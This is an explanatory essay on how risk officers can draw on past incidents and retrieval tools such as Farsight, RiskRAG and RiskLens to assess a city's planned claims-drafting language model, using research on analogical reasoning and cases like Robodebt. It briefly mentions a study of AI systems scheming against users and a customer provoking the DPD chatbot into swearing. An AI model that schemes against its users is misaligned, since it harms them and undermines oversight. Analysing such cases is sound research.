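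The two sides make similar predictions about risk assessment. Everyone has made up an excuse, but few people have a mental category for "an official treats a machine's guess as proof". If Raynal and Sander are right, people without such a category will rely on surface similarity, as Gentner, Trench and Minervino would also predict. The disagreement matters more for deciding how to improve risk assessment. If categories guide recall, an organisation can help its assessors by teaching them names for common failure mechanisms.

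### What experts do differently

Novick compared novice and expert mathematicians in 1988. She had them solve a problem after studying others that had either a similar story or a similar solution. Both groups often began by recalling a problem that only looked similar, but the experts discarded it sooner. According to Gentner, people also get better at recalling purely structural matches as they learn a field, perhaps because they learn its general patterns along with its technical terms. Someone who knows the term "positive feedback loop" can connect melting ice that speeds up warming with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

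An assessor who knows the term *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, can similarly connect a caseworker with a pilot or a police officer. But such expertise is specific to a field. A machine-learning engineer is likely to think of other language models, and a welfare lawyer of other wrongful refusals. The city would do well to ask each of them for precedents before either hears the other's list.

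### Two benefits scandals and a swearing chatbot

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. Welfare recipients had reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The scheme spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and treated any difference from the reported earnings as a likely overpayment. Someone who had worked for six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six could therefore appear to have hidden income. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

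The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model used nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. The authority could make parents repay a whole year's benefit for small mistakes in their paperwork. It wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause, because officials also pursued many families through investigations of childcare agencies.

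In January 2024, the delivery company DPD switched off part of its customer-service chatbot after a frustrated customer got it to swear and write a poem about how useless it was.

An officer assessing the city's claims model might think of any of these cases. The table sets them beside it.

| | City's claims model (planned) | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | DPD chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
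| Technology | large language model | simple arithmetic | self-learning risk model | large language model |
| Output | queue and draft letter | apparent debt | risk score | reply to a customer |
| Human check | caseworker signs | little or none in many cases | official reviews without seeing reasons | none before the reply |
| Who has to put a mistake right | claimant, on appeal | recipient | parent | company |
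| Harm | wrongful refusal | false debt | stopped benefits, large repayments | embarrassment |

If the officer thinks of the purchase as "a large language model", the DPD chatbot comes to mind easily. It uses the same technology, but it failed because a customer provoked it in conversation, and claimants will not converse with the city's model. Robodebt used no machine learning, but in both Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, an agency drew a conclusion about someone from incomplete information, acted on it without properly checking the evidence, and left that person to prove it wrong. The arrest over a mistranslated greeting may have happened the same way, if the police relied on the translation alone. Caseworkers who saw only the label "probably refuse" and a fluent letter before signing would be in much the same position as the Dutch officials.

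Robodebt is a poorer guide in other respects. The claims model would repeat Robodebt's error only if it estimated monthly income from a yearly figure. The officer can test for this on old claims from people with irregular earnings. And because the model would handle new claims, its mistakes would not produce demands for money that people had already spent, although a wrongful refusal could still cause someone to lose their home.

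### False matches and missed matches

Assessors can misjudge similarity in two ways. They make a *false match* when they follow a source case that resembles the target only on the surface, and a *missed match* when they fail to use a source case that looks different but has the same failure mechanism.

An officer who relied on the DPD case would make a false match, and might ask the vendor for a profanity filter and spend two of the few available weeks checking draft letters for rude language. The filter would do no harm, but nobody would have looked at how caseworkers read the letters. False matches can also reassure people wrongly. Suppose the same language model has summarised council minutes for three years without a complaint. That record is weak evidence about rent claims, because hardly anyone loses money when a summary of the minutes is wrong. Even Robodebt can be a false match. A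 critic who hears the words "benefits" and "automated" might call a tool that reminds claimants of deadlines "another Robodebt", although the tool draws no conclusions about anyone.

A colleague reviewing the assessment can catch a false match because the officer has cited the case and described the resemblance. A missed match is much harder to catch because the assessment doesn't mention the case, so reviewers can find it only by looking beyond the cited cases.

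The two errors can also occur together. Leon, Rivas and Trench (2024), in *Analogical Reasoning During Hypothesis Generation*, asked people why a species of tree flowers only once in its life. All of them had already read an invented account of pangolins that breed only once because pregnancy leaves behind a substance that prevents further ovulation. This account suggests a good answer, which is that flowering might leave a similar substance in the tree. Some participants had also read about another tree, which no longer renews its bark because the heavy rains it needs have stopped. That account is a poor guide because it doesn't explain why the first tree flowers even once.

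About 42 per cent of people remembered the pangolins, whether or not they had read about the other tree. Among those who remembered the pangolins and had not read about the other tree, 12 of 19 used the pangolin explanation, compared with only 3 of 15 among those who remembered both. The numbers are small, and the researchers call this part of the study exploratory. If this difference is real, an officer who remembers both Robodebt and the chatbot may still give Robodebt too little weight, because the chatbot looks much more like the case being assessed.

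### Comparing two cases before using either

The best-tested remedy is to compare two earlier cases with each other before applying either to the new one. People who do this notice what the cases have in common and pay less attention to the incidental details of each. They can then remember the shared pattern separately from the two cases and recognise it in a new setting.

Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Gentner tested this on management students in 1999. The students read the same two cases, in which negotiators disagreed about what would happen and solved the problem with a contract whose terms depended on the outcome. Some students analysed each case separately, and others compared the two. In a later negotiation, those who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely as the others to use such a contract.

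Comparing examples can also help people recall older memories. In *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009), people who compared two examples of a negotiation became better at recalling earlier events with the same structure, including events from their own lives. This is the more useful result for an assessor, who may have read about the right precedent years ago but associated it with a different topic.

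A 2013 meta-analysis by Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn combined 57 experiments on learning from cases. On average, people who compared cases did half a standard deviation better (*d* = 0.50) than people who studied in other ways, such as taking the cases one at a time. A typical person who compared cases would therefore have outperformed about 69 per cent of the others. The figure measures learning in general, so assessors looking for precedents under a deadline may gain more or less than students do.

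Comparing cases helps only if they share a mechanism. Trench and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared the tumour puzzle with an unrelated one about stopping a candle from dripping wax on the floor. The comparison produced no coherent general idea, and participants were no better at recalling useful analogies afterwards. Naming the mechanism also seems to help. Raynal and colleagues report that Snoddy and Kurtz had good results when they asked people to summarise several analogous problems, gave the problems a common label and had people practise applying it to new examples.

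The benefits officer could begin by comparing Robodebt with the Dutch scandal and writing one sentence about how the harm came about, without the words "benefits" or "algorithm". The sentence might be "An organisation acts on a conclusion about someone without checking the evidence, and leaves that person to prove it wrong." The officer is then more likely to remember a bank that froze an account after a false fraud alert, or a school that punished a pupil because software had flagged an essay.

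The two scandals also differ in how much human review took place. Under Robodebt, often no official looked at the evidence, but in the Dutch system officials did review the flagged applications, and parents still suffered. The officer can cite the Dutch case in response to the vendor's assurance that a caseworker signs every letter.

However, both scandals involved welfare, so comparing them may leave in details that are specific to welfare and unrelated to the mechanism. For example, the officer might think the demand for repayment is essential and conclude that a system for new claims is safe. Adding the arrest to the comparison would correct this, because it involved no demand for repayment.

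## Software that retrieves past cases and its effect on assessors

An officer who has written a good sentence about how Robodebt caused harm still has to find other cases that fit it. A single library may hold thousands of incidents, too many to read in a few weeks. Software can compare a description of the new system with all of them in seconds, but it may still favour cases that are only superficially similar, as people often do when recalling cases from memory.

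### Matching texts by their embeddings

Most of these tools use *embeddings*. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, and developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list describes an arrow in a space with many dimensions. *Cosine similarity* measures how nearly two arrows, a and b, point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

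The software multiplies the first number in one list by the first in the other, does the same for each later pair, and adds up the results. It then divides the total by the length of each of the two arrows that the lists represent, so that only their directions matter. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for how much a text concerns welfare, translation and policing. The description of the city's claims model might be (3, 1, 0). A report about a welfare agency's chatbot that insulted a tenant might be (2, 0, 0), and the report of the arrest over a mistranslated greeting might be (0, 2, 2). The claims model has a similarity of 0.95 to the chatbot report and 0.22 to the arrest report, so the search lists the chatbot report first. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, and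 they capture more than topic. They also let a search for "benefits" find a report that only uses the word "welfare". But most of the text in an incident report usually describes the product and the people involved, so two reports about the same subject tend to score as similar even if the harm happened in different ways.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of this kind for people who build applications by prompting a language model. Each time a user runs a prompt, the software compares it with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database. Two cut-offs, 0.69 and 0.75, sort the reports into irrelevant, remotely relevant and moderately relevant. A symbol shows the number of reports in each of the two relevant groups as a rough indication of the prompt's risk, and a sidebar lists up to 30 of their headlines. The symbol therefore indicates low risk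 for an application unlike anything in the database, even if that application is dangerous.

To illustrate the tool, Wang and colleagues invent a teacher who wants a language model to comment on pupils' essays. The software finds reports about AI in education, but they are mainly about students cheating with AI rather than teachers grading with it. In their user study, the software responded to a prompt for a maths tutor with articles about chatbots that make things up, which some participants found too generic to be useful.

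A second tool, *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), searches the documentation of other AI models as well as incidents. Developers often publish a *model card*, a short document on what a model is for and where it fails. RiskRAG uses a new model's description to find the most similar cards, and a language model then turns their risk sections into a draft list of risks for the new model. The researchers tested this on popular models whose developers had already written about risks. With five cards retrieved for each model, the best embedding method recovered 71 per cent of the risks the developers had listed, and about a third of the risks it retrieved were on the developers' lists. An older method that counts words and short phrases did equally well, but the researchers preferred the embedding method because it covered a broader range of relevant risks when they read the results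 for ten popular models. With fifteen cards, the embedding method recovered 78 per cent of the listed risks, but only 15 per cent of what it retrieved was on the lists.

Some of the extra risks were real risks the developers had left out, so the low percentages understate the tool's quality. The test also measures agreement with what developers wrote, and developers can overlook a harm or list one that never happens.

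### The RiskLens ranker

*RiskLens*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines text similarity with labels. It holds 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and descriptions of 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, labels each description by choosing one value per feature from a fixed list, such as "computer vision" for the technology or "healthcare" for the domain. The first version had eight features. After watching people use it, the researchers added thirteen more, including failure mechanism, harm category and existing safeguards.

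The software scores how relevant an incident I is to a product P:

score(P, I) = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₂₁m₂₁ + β_text s + c)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for that feature, and 0 otherwise. Each β is the weight of a feature, s is the similarity of the two texts, and c is a constant. The *sigmoid* function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of the incidents.

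Readers can use the published weights to work out what the software would favour. Suppose it has to rank two incidents for the city's claims model. One involves the welfare agency's rude chatbot, which also runs on a large language model. In the other, a bank's old fraud filter froze a customer's account after a false alert, and the customer had to prove that the money was legitimate. The table assumes that GPT-4o labels both cases sensibly.

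| Feature | Weight | Rude chatbot | Frozen account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 0.791 | match | no match |
| Application domain | 0.823 | match | no match |
| Failure mechanism | 0.356 | no match | match |
| Harm category | 0.561 | no match | match |
| Total | | 1.614 | 0.917 |

If the other terms are equal, the chatbot incident ranks higher. For example, if they add up to −1 for both incidents, the chatbot scores 0.65 and the frozen account 0.48. But the frozen account is the better precedent, because the officer's main worry is that the city will act on a mistaken output and leave the claimant to correct the mistake.

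Robodebt would score higher than either. It shares the claims model's domain, likely failure mechanism and type of harm, which adds 1.740 to its score. So the software can find a good precedent in the same field, where the officer might well have found it anyway, but it is less likely to find one in banking or policing.

The researchers obtained these weights by having GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents on six scales and then fitting the formula to the average rating. One scale covered how well the application domains matched, and none covered the failure mechanism. The paper doesn't describe different scales for the 21-feature version. A large weight on domain is to be expected from such ratings. The weights therefore don't measure how much each feature matters to whether a harm will recur, and the smaller weight on failure mechanism is not evidence that mechanisms matter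 less.

The failure-mechanism feature has two further problems. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o describes an incident's mechanism as a "design flaw", a label broad enough to fit both Robodebt and a car with badly placed brake lights. The feature also requires GPT-4o to assign a failure mechanism to a new product that has not failed yet. For the claims model, the software would have to guess how the system will go wrong before it could search for cases that might help the officer work that out.

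### GPT-4o as labeller and judge

The researchers tested the first version on 50 products that they had not used in training. For each product, they compared the ranker's top five incidents with the top five from a plain embedding search. They gave GPT-4o one incident from each list, without identifying the method that had produced it, and asked which was more relevant to the product's risks. GPT-4o chose the ranker's incident in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2 per cent. With the 21-feature version, it chose the ranker's incident in 224 of 245, or 91.4 per cent.

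The researchers changed the judging criteria for the second test as well as adding features, so the five-point rise in the success rate may not be due to the extra features. They told GPT-4o to consider such things as legal setting, affected groups and failure mechanisms. GPT-4o was therefore judging the new version partly on considerations that the researchers had just built into it.

Both results are also somewhat circular, because GPT-4o labelled the features, rated the training pairs and judged the outcome. Unlike the embedding search, the ranker had learned to predict GPT-4o's relevance ratings. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons by the same criteria and a second verified the judgments. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so its judgments were evidently not unusual. But the human judges were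 members of the research team and, like GPT-4o, they judged relevance from descriptions, without knowing whether any of the products had later hurt someone.

Individual comparisons give a better idea of what the ranker can do. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, the ranker chose an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account information. The embedding search chose a dispute over the images Adobe used to train its image generator. The ranker's choice is clearly more useful, even though it came from a different field than the wallet.

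The embedding search did better for Out Of The Blue, a product that helps businesses decide when to intervene in urgent problems. The ranker returned an incident about ChatGPT's use of conversations as training data. The embedding search returned naviHealth's use of AI to deny insurance cover for care after a hospital stay, including to patients who reportedly still needed the care. GPT-4o rated the naviHealth case higher because both naviHealth's system and Out Of The Blue influence consequential decisions. An officer assessing a system that drafts refusals of rent support would also want to see that case.

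### Adding a structural comparison

The two-stage model of memory that Gentner and her co-authors used to explain the hawk experiments also runs as a computer program. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) describes how it works. The name stands for "many are called but few are chosen".

In the first stage, the model represents each memory by a list of how often each kind of relation and attribute occurs in it. It multiplies this list by the list for the new situation, much as an embedding search does, and keeps every memory whose score is within 10 per cent of the best. This is quick but ignores how the parts fit together, so "The model misled the caseworker" and "the caseworker misled the model" would have the same list.

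In the second stage, a program called the structure-mapping engine compares the few remaining memories with the new situation in detail. It first pairs statements that contain the same relation, which also pairs the things those statements are about. It then combines consistent pairings into larger matches. It passes part of each matched statement's score down to the things that statement connects, to reproduce people's preference for linked systems of causes.

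Forbus and colleagues illustrate this with two pictures. In the first, a man, Grant, repairs a robot. In the second, a robot repairs a car while a man, Jack, types at the robot's keyboard. The program's best match pairs Grant with the second robot, since both are doing the repairing, and the first robot with the car, since both are broken. Someone looking for similar objects would instead pair the two men and the two robots. Matching the police in the mistranslation case with the city's caseworkers takes the kind of comparison the program makes.

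RiskLens has no such second stage. Its formula adds up the matching features one at a time without checking whether they are connected in the same way. The researchers mention that a language model could re-rank a shortlist, which might add some of this structural comparison.

Re-ranking could remove false matches from the shortlist, but RiskLens displays only five incidents by default. If the frozen bank account ranked fortieth, a second stage that examined only those five would miss it. Forbus and colleagues could accept this limitation because they wanted to model people's reliance on surface similarity. Designers of software for assessors have no reason to reproduce that reliance, and with a library of about two thousand incidents, they could probably run the careful comparison on every record.

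Preparing the records is the harder problem. The structure-mapping engine needs formal statements, such as a formal version of "Grant is repairing the robot because it is broken." Incident libraries contain news articles and short summaries in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formal statements.

### Analogy in language models

A language model could do the translation, or it could read two cases and judge directly whether they are analogous. Recent experiments suggest some caution about the second option. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, gave language models a story and asked which of two others was analogous to it. One had the same structure as the first story, and the other, the wrong answer, shared many of its nouns. They asked each question twice, reversing the order of the options, and counted an answer as correct only if the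 model chose the right story both times.

They also examined the models' internal representations of the stories, looking at each layer of the network for pairs of words, one from each story, that were each other's closest match. When a model answered correctly, the first story had more of these pairs with the analogous story than with the misleading one, but the reverse was true at most layers when it answered wrongly. The models apparently made the false matches that people make.

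Missing the structure does not fully explain these failures, since a simple classifier could use the middle layers of one model to tell analogous stories from superficially similar ones about 83 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues used word puzzles such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ___". They took puzzles a model had failed and replaced the first pair with one from a puzzle it had solved. This corrected at most 38 per cent of the failures, so the models often had trouble applying a relation to something new even when they had a good example of it. A model like this might describe Robodebt's failure accurately and still not recognise the same failure in the claims model.

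However, the experiments used small models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An officer in late 2026 can use far more capable models, and these results do not show how often they make the same mistake.

Other researchers have tried to combine language models with structural matching. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier tests, language models did as well as people on analogies between similar-looking stories, but often did worse than guessing when the stories looked different. The paper's system, YARN, uses a language model to divide each story into events and restate each event in more general terms. A separate program then matches the events of one story with those of another.

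In one story, an employee with too many projects keeps working hard, and his boss offers him a raise. The YARN system restates the raise as "work reward", classes it as a "gain" and places it in the story's conclusion. It can then match the raise with a good ending in a story unrelated to work. On two collections of test stories, these restatements consistently improved the results, and YARN matched or outperformed language models working alone.

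Khojasteh and colleagues report that the system still had difficulty choosing the right level of abstraction and dealing with causes that a story leaves unstated. Both would matter a great deal with AI incidents. A description as general as "a mistake harms someone" fits nearly every record in a library, while one as specific as "a mistranslated greeting leads to an arrest" fits only one. Many records also leave the cause unstated because nobody has established it, as with the driverless bus in Toyooka.

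An officer can try a simple version of the same idea with an ordinary embedding search by pasting in the sentence about how Robodebt caused harm instead of the vendor's product description. This removes the words that would otherwise draw the search towards chatbots and welfare software. The search may still fail if the library's summaries describe products in detail but barely describe how the harm happened.

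### What people do with the cases they are shown

Finding a good case is useful only if it changes what the assessor notices or does. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees before finishing Farsight, and none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts. Even a mediocre precedent might help someone who would otherwise not consider harm.

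The researchers then tested the tool on 42 other Google employees. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, possible harms from software that shortens emails. They next listed harms from a system that detects toxic text, using one of three tools: the full Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on anticipating harms with a published list of harm types. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people used each tool.

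On average, participants who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. Before using a tool, most participants began looking for harms by considering ways the software could fail. Afterwards, more of them began by imagining who would use it and for what. One participant said that in the first task they had taken "a very engineering or a very broad feature perspective".

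A longer list of harms is not necessarily better. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool each participant had used. None of the tools significantly changed the average scores. But the raters barely agreed, with kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. Three raters gave this harm 1, 4 and 3 out of 4 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real improvement or decline in the quality of the lists.

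The study also cannot show that the incidents caused the gain. Both versions of Farsight displayed them beside uses and harms that a language model had generated for the user's own application. Participants rated the incident panel as less useful than the other features, and some complained that the incidents weren't very relevant or that they would have to read whole articles to benefit from them. The written guide contained no comparable examples, real or generated, so the generated examples may have contributed more to the longer lists than the incidents did.

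Some participants did use the incidents well. When participants assessed a system for detecting toxic text, the software often retrieved a useful precedent, a report about bias in software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Some people quickly realised that a toxicity detector could be biased in the same way, while others saw the same report and passed over it.

The RiskLens researchers studied 21 people who were familiar with AI, mostly graduate students and researchers. Each chose a product, diagrammed a plan for assessing its risks, explored incidents the software recommended, and then revised the plan if they wished. They rated their revised plans higher on all eleven scales, including completeness, rigour and confidence. The study had no control group, and nobody else rated the plans. People who spend an hour or two thinking about a plan may well prefer the later version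 whatever software they use.

One participant described starting with "a gut feeling" and then using the incident descriptions to justify a rating, and said this "made my decision feel more defensible". That could be an improvement, since a colleague can challenge a cited case more easily than a feeling. It could also mean the participant found evidence for a rating they had already chosen. The study has no measure that would distinguish the two.

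The participants were also good at finding reasons why an incident might not apply. One pointed out that a privacy case would be irrelevant to a company that already had its users' informed consent. Comments like this led the researchers to add features for safeguards and legal setting. But they acknowledge that labeling a safeguard as present can't show whether the safeguard would stop a particular failure.

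### Copied risks and changes of mind

Rao and colleagues found that developers who reuse earlier risk assessments without any help can end up copying them word for word. In July 2024 they collected about 461,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact copies of the text in another card. Removing the duplicates left 2,672 sections.

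Copying a risk section is sometimes reasonable, because many models on the site are modified versions of others and may inherit their faults. But the copied text cannot cover what the modification changed. A developer who copies it treats the earlier model as a precedent without checking whether the new model shares the relevant features.

Rao and colleagues designed RiskRAG to produce more specific output. GPT-4o adapts the risks from similar model cards and incidents to the new model, links them to possible uses and suggests remedies. The software ranks risks higher if they apply to more of those uses or have already appeared in the AI Incident Database. It therefore puts disclosing personal data above repeating biases in training data if only the first came from a recorded incident. This ordering is simple, but a single recorded incident is weak evidence of how likely a harm is.

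In a first study, 50 developers each wrote two emails asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. They used an ordinary model card for one email and a RiskRAG report for the other, and 74 per cent preferred the report. The developers rated it one point higher on a five-point scale for covering a wide range of risks and for suggesting clear remedies.

The second study came closer to measuring judgment. Its 115 participants (38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals) chose between two models for a media company to use for a task such as transcribing speech for subtitles. They then read about a related incident, in which a model had invented violent language during pauses in speech, along with either the models' ordinary risk sections or their RiskRAG reports. After that they could change their choice. Three of the researchers scored the participants' written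 explanations on the risks and remedies mentioned and on how well the participants weighed the model's benefits against its risks. Developers and designers gave significantly better explanations with RiskRAG. Media professionals also scored higher with it, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either kind of document. Their confidence fell further with RiskRAG, and the researchers suggest that concrete examples of harm made people more careful. The extra fall was not statistically significant, however, and participants in both conditions had read about an incident, which may itself have lowered their confidence.

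With RiskRAG, 82 per cent of the developers changed their choice of model, compared with 76 per cent when they read the ordinary risk sections. The researchers had picked pairs of models with similar strengths and risks so that neither would be the right answer. This made it easier to study how people deliberated, but it also made it impossible to tell whether the developers changed their choice for the better.

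### A library in the classroom

People can also browse a library of past cases without any ranking software. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, studied this in a graduate course on the social effects of AI. In an 80-minute class, each student explored a page of ten incidents, chose one, and wrote down who had been responsible, who had been harmed and what had been done about it. Groups then looked for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. Of the 36 students who answered a questionnaire before or after the class, 30 answered both.

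Two-thirds of the students said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course. One student had already been worried about facial recognition but had not realised that entertainment venues were using it. After the exercise, more students chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value for responsible AI, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency.

Feffer and colleagues suspect that the database's contents influenced this shift, because it held many reports of incidents such as self-driving car accidents. The study had no control group, and 30 students are too few to establish the cause. But if the researchers are right, browsing a library can change people's priorities to reflect what it contains. The benefits officer might become more worried about physical danger, even though the claims model mainly threatens people's income. An embedding search would at least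 leave out most of the car accidents, although it might return reports of rude chatbots instead.

### Scoring assessments against later harms

These studies measured preferences, confidence, the number of harms people listed and how well they explained their choices. None compared people's assessments with the harms that later occurred. A tool could have done well in all of these studies by helping people write longer and more persuasive assessments, even if it didn't help them predict harms more accurately.

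A better test would use many AI systems that organisations were about to deploy. Researchers would give assessors the same documents about each system and randomly assign them to receive nothing more, a written checklist, incidents picked at random, incidents from an embedding search, or incidents that experts had matched by failure mechanism. Including random incidents would let researchers check whether retrieving the right cases adds anything to simply reading about AI failures. No group should receive harms invented by a language model unless the researchers test those separately.

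Each assessor would list specific harms and give the probability that each would occur within a year. "The system may be unfair" would be too vague to check later, so assessors would instead write statements such as "At least five claimants will wrongly lose a month's rent support because the model misread a foreign-language statement."

The scoring should not reward people merely for writing long lists. Researchers could pool the harms that all the assessors had listed for a system and treat any harm an assessor left out as having a probability of zero. They could then use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

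Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose the pooled list for the claims model contains three harms: refusals caused by mistranslation, by an overlooked page and by an outdated income limit. The first and third occur. An officer who gave the first a probability of 0.3, gave the second 0.2 and didn't think of the third would score (0.49 + 0.04 + 1)/3, or 0.51. A colleague who gave all three a probability of 0.3 would score 0.36. The colleague does better mainly because they thought of the income limit. If the colleague had also given a probability of 0.3 to a far-fetched harm that did not occur, that would have added 0.09 to the total before averaging.

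Auditors would have to determine which harms had occurred by examining every system with equal effort, whether or not anyone had complained, and without knowing what the assessors had predicted. At the benefits office, they could check a random sample of refusals against the original documents. If the researchers relied on press coverage instead, an assessor who had read many news reports might score well by predicting what journalists would cover.

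The study would need many systems as well as many assessors. If one system in twenty did serious harm within a year, a study of 200 systems would include only about ten such cases, and adding assessors would not increase that number. Researchers could learn faster from more common harms, such as wrongful refusals that an office later reverses.

A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. If the officer foresees mistranslations and the city hires a translator, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. The researchers could keep the forecasts secret until the end of the year, but it would be wrong to withhold a credible warning that people would lose their homes. One alternative is to run the claims model on real applications while caseworkers decide them without seeing its output. Auditors could then count the wrongful refusals the model would have drafted, without anyone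 losing money because of them. They would still not know how many of those mistakes a caseworker would have caught.

Researchers could get results sooner by using systems whose history they already know. They would remove the names, give assessors only what was available before each launch, and exclude all later incidents from the library. But a language model that helped with the search might have learned from news reports what happened after launch. To avoid this, they would have to choose systems launched after the model's training data ends, or use an older model.

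## Harms and cases missing from the record

Search software can return only cases that someone has added to a library. Suppose a city buys the claims model, and the model wrongly refuses rent support to a woman who wrote her claim in Tigrinya. For a risk officer elsewhere to find her case, someone has to notice that the refusal was wrong, trace the mistake to the software and report it publicly, and then the report has to be added to a library. Many harms never get through all four steps, and some kinds get through much less often than others.

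### From harm to record

The woman may not notice anything wrong. She receives an official letter and may assume she didn't qualify. Slow harms are even harder to notice, because they don't happen on a particular day. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists growing dependence, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional difficulties as examples, which rarely produce an event that anyone could report. Companies that monitor their own systems also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

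Even if she appeals and wins, she has no reason to suspect a language model, because a caseworker signed the letter. Some people also hide their use of AI. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents and warn that, for this reason, unsanctioned use at work or in universities may be common but seldom reported. Users may also lack the knowledge to recognise a failure. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches posts on the social network X for signs that AI systems have schemed against their users, notes that less technical users may see such behaviour without realising that anything is wrong.

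People who understand what happened often can't or won't report it. Confidentiality rules prevent many professional developers from sharing transcripts, and may prevent a caseworker from sharing claimants' files. Companies have little incentive to publicise faults they find while designing and testing a product, so near misses mostly stay inside the company. The best evidence about causes mostly stays there too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have the documentation and system access to diagnose a failure, while outsiders can't analyse incidents that developers record only internally.

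In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database received between late May and mid-November 2025. Misuse, such as deepfakes and disinformation, accounted for 61 per cent, and unreliable outputs for 27 per cent. Few involved bias or *drift*, a loss of accuracy as the world changes after training. Huwyler suspects that companies often keep such failures to themselves. The figures can't confirm this, but the benefits officer should take the possibility seriously, because a model that keeps drafting letters using last year's income limit has much the same problem as drift.

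In the last step, a library has to find and accept the report. The AI Incident Database's editors still link new reports to existing incidents by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes automating this task. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to US investors, warns that libraries built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A small vendor's failure that appears only in a Finnish local paper could easily go unrecorded.

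Losses at each step multiply. The invented figures below follow 1,000 wrongful refusals and 1,000 deepfake videos of politicians.

| Step | Wrongful refusals left | Deepfakes left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 400 | 900 |
| Someone traces it to AI | 100 | 800 |
| Someone reports it publicly | 10 | 400 |
| A library picks it up | 5 | 200 |

An officer who browsed this library would see 40 deepfakes for every wrongful refusal, although the two were equally common.

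Libraries can also overcount, because one product may generate many reports and different libraries may record related events separately. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That seems right for the total amount of harm. But an officer can't use lower bounds to decide which of two harms is more common, because a bound may be close to the true count for deepfakes and far below it for refusals.

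### What the news covers

Most libraries depend on the news, so they reflect what journalists choose to cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared coverage in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. From 31,252 English-language articles, GPT-4o picked out 12,385 that described negative effects of AI and sorted the effects into seven categories. The table shows the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of three categories.

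| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Only 9.3 per cent of the articles mentioned risks from the way people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much. This category received the least coverage, although it matters most to the benefits officer. A library built from these articles would contain few cases in which, for example, a caseworker signs whatever the model drafts.

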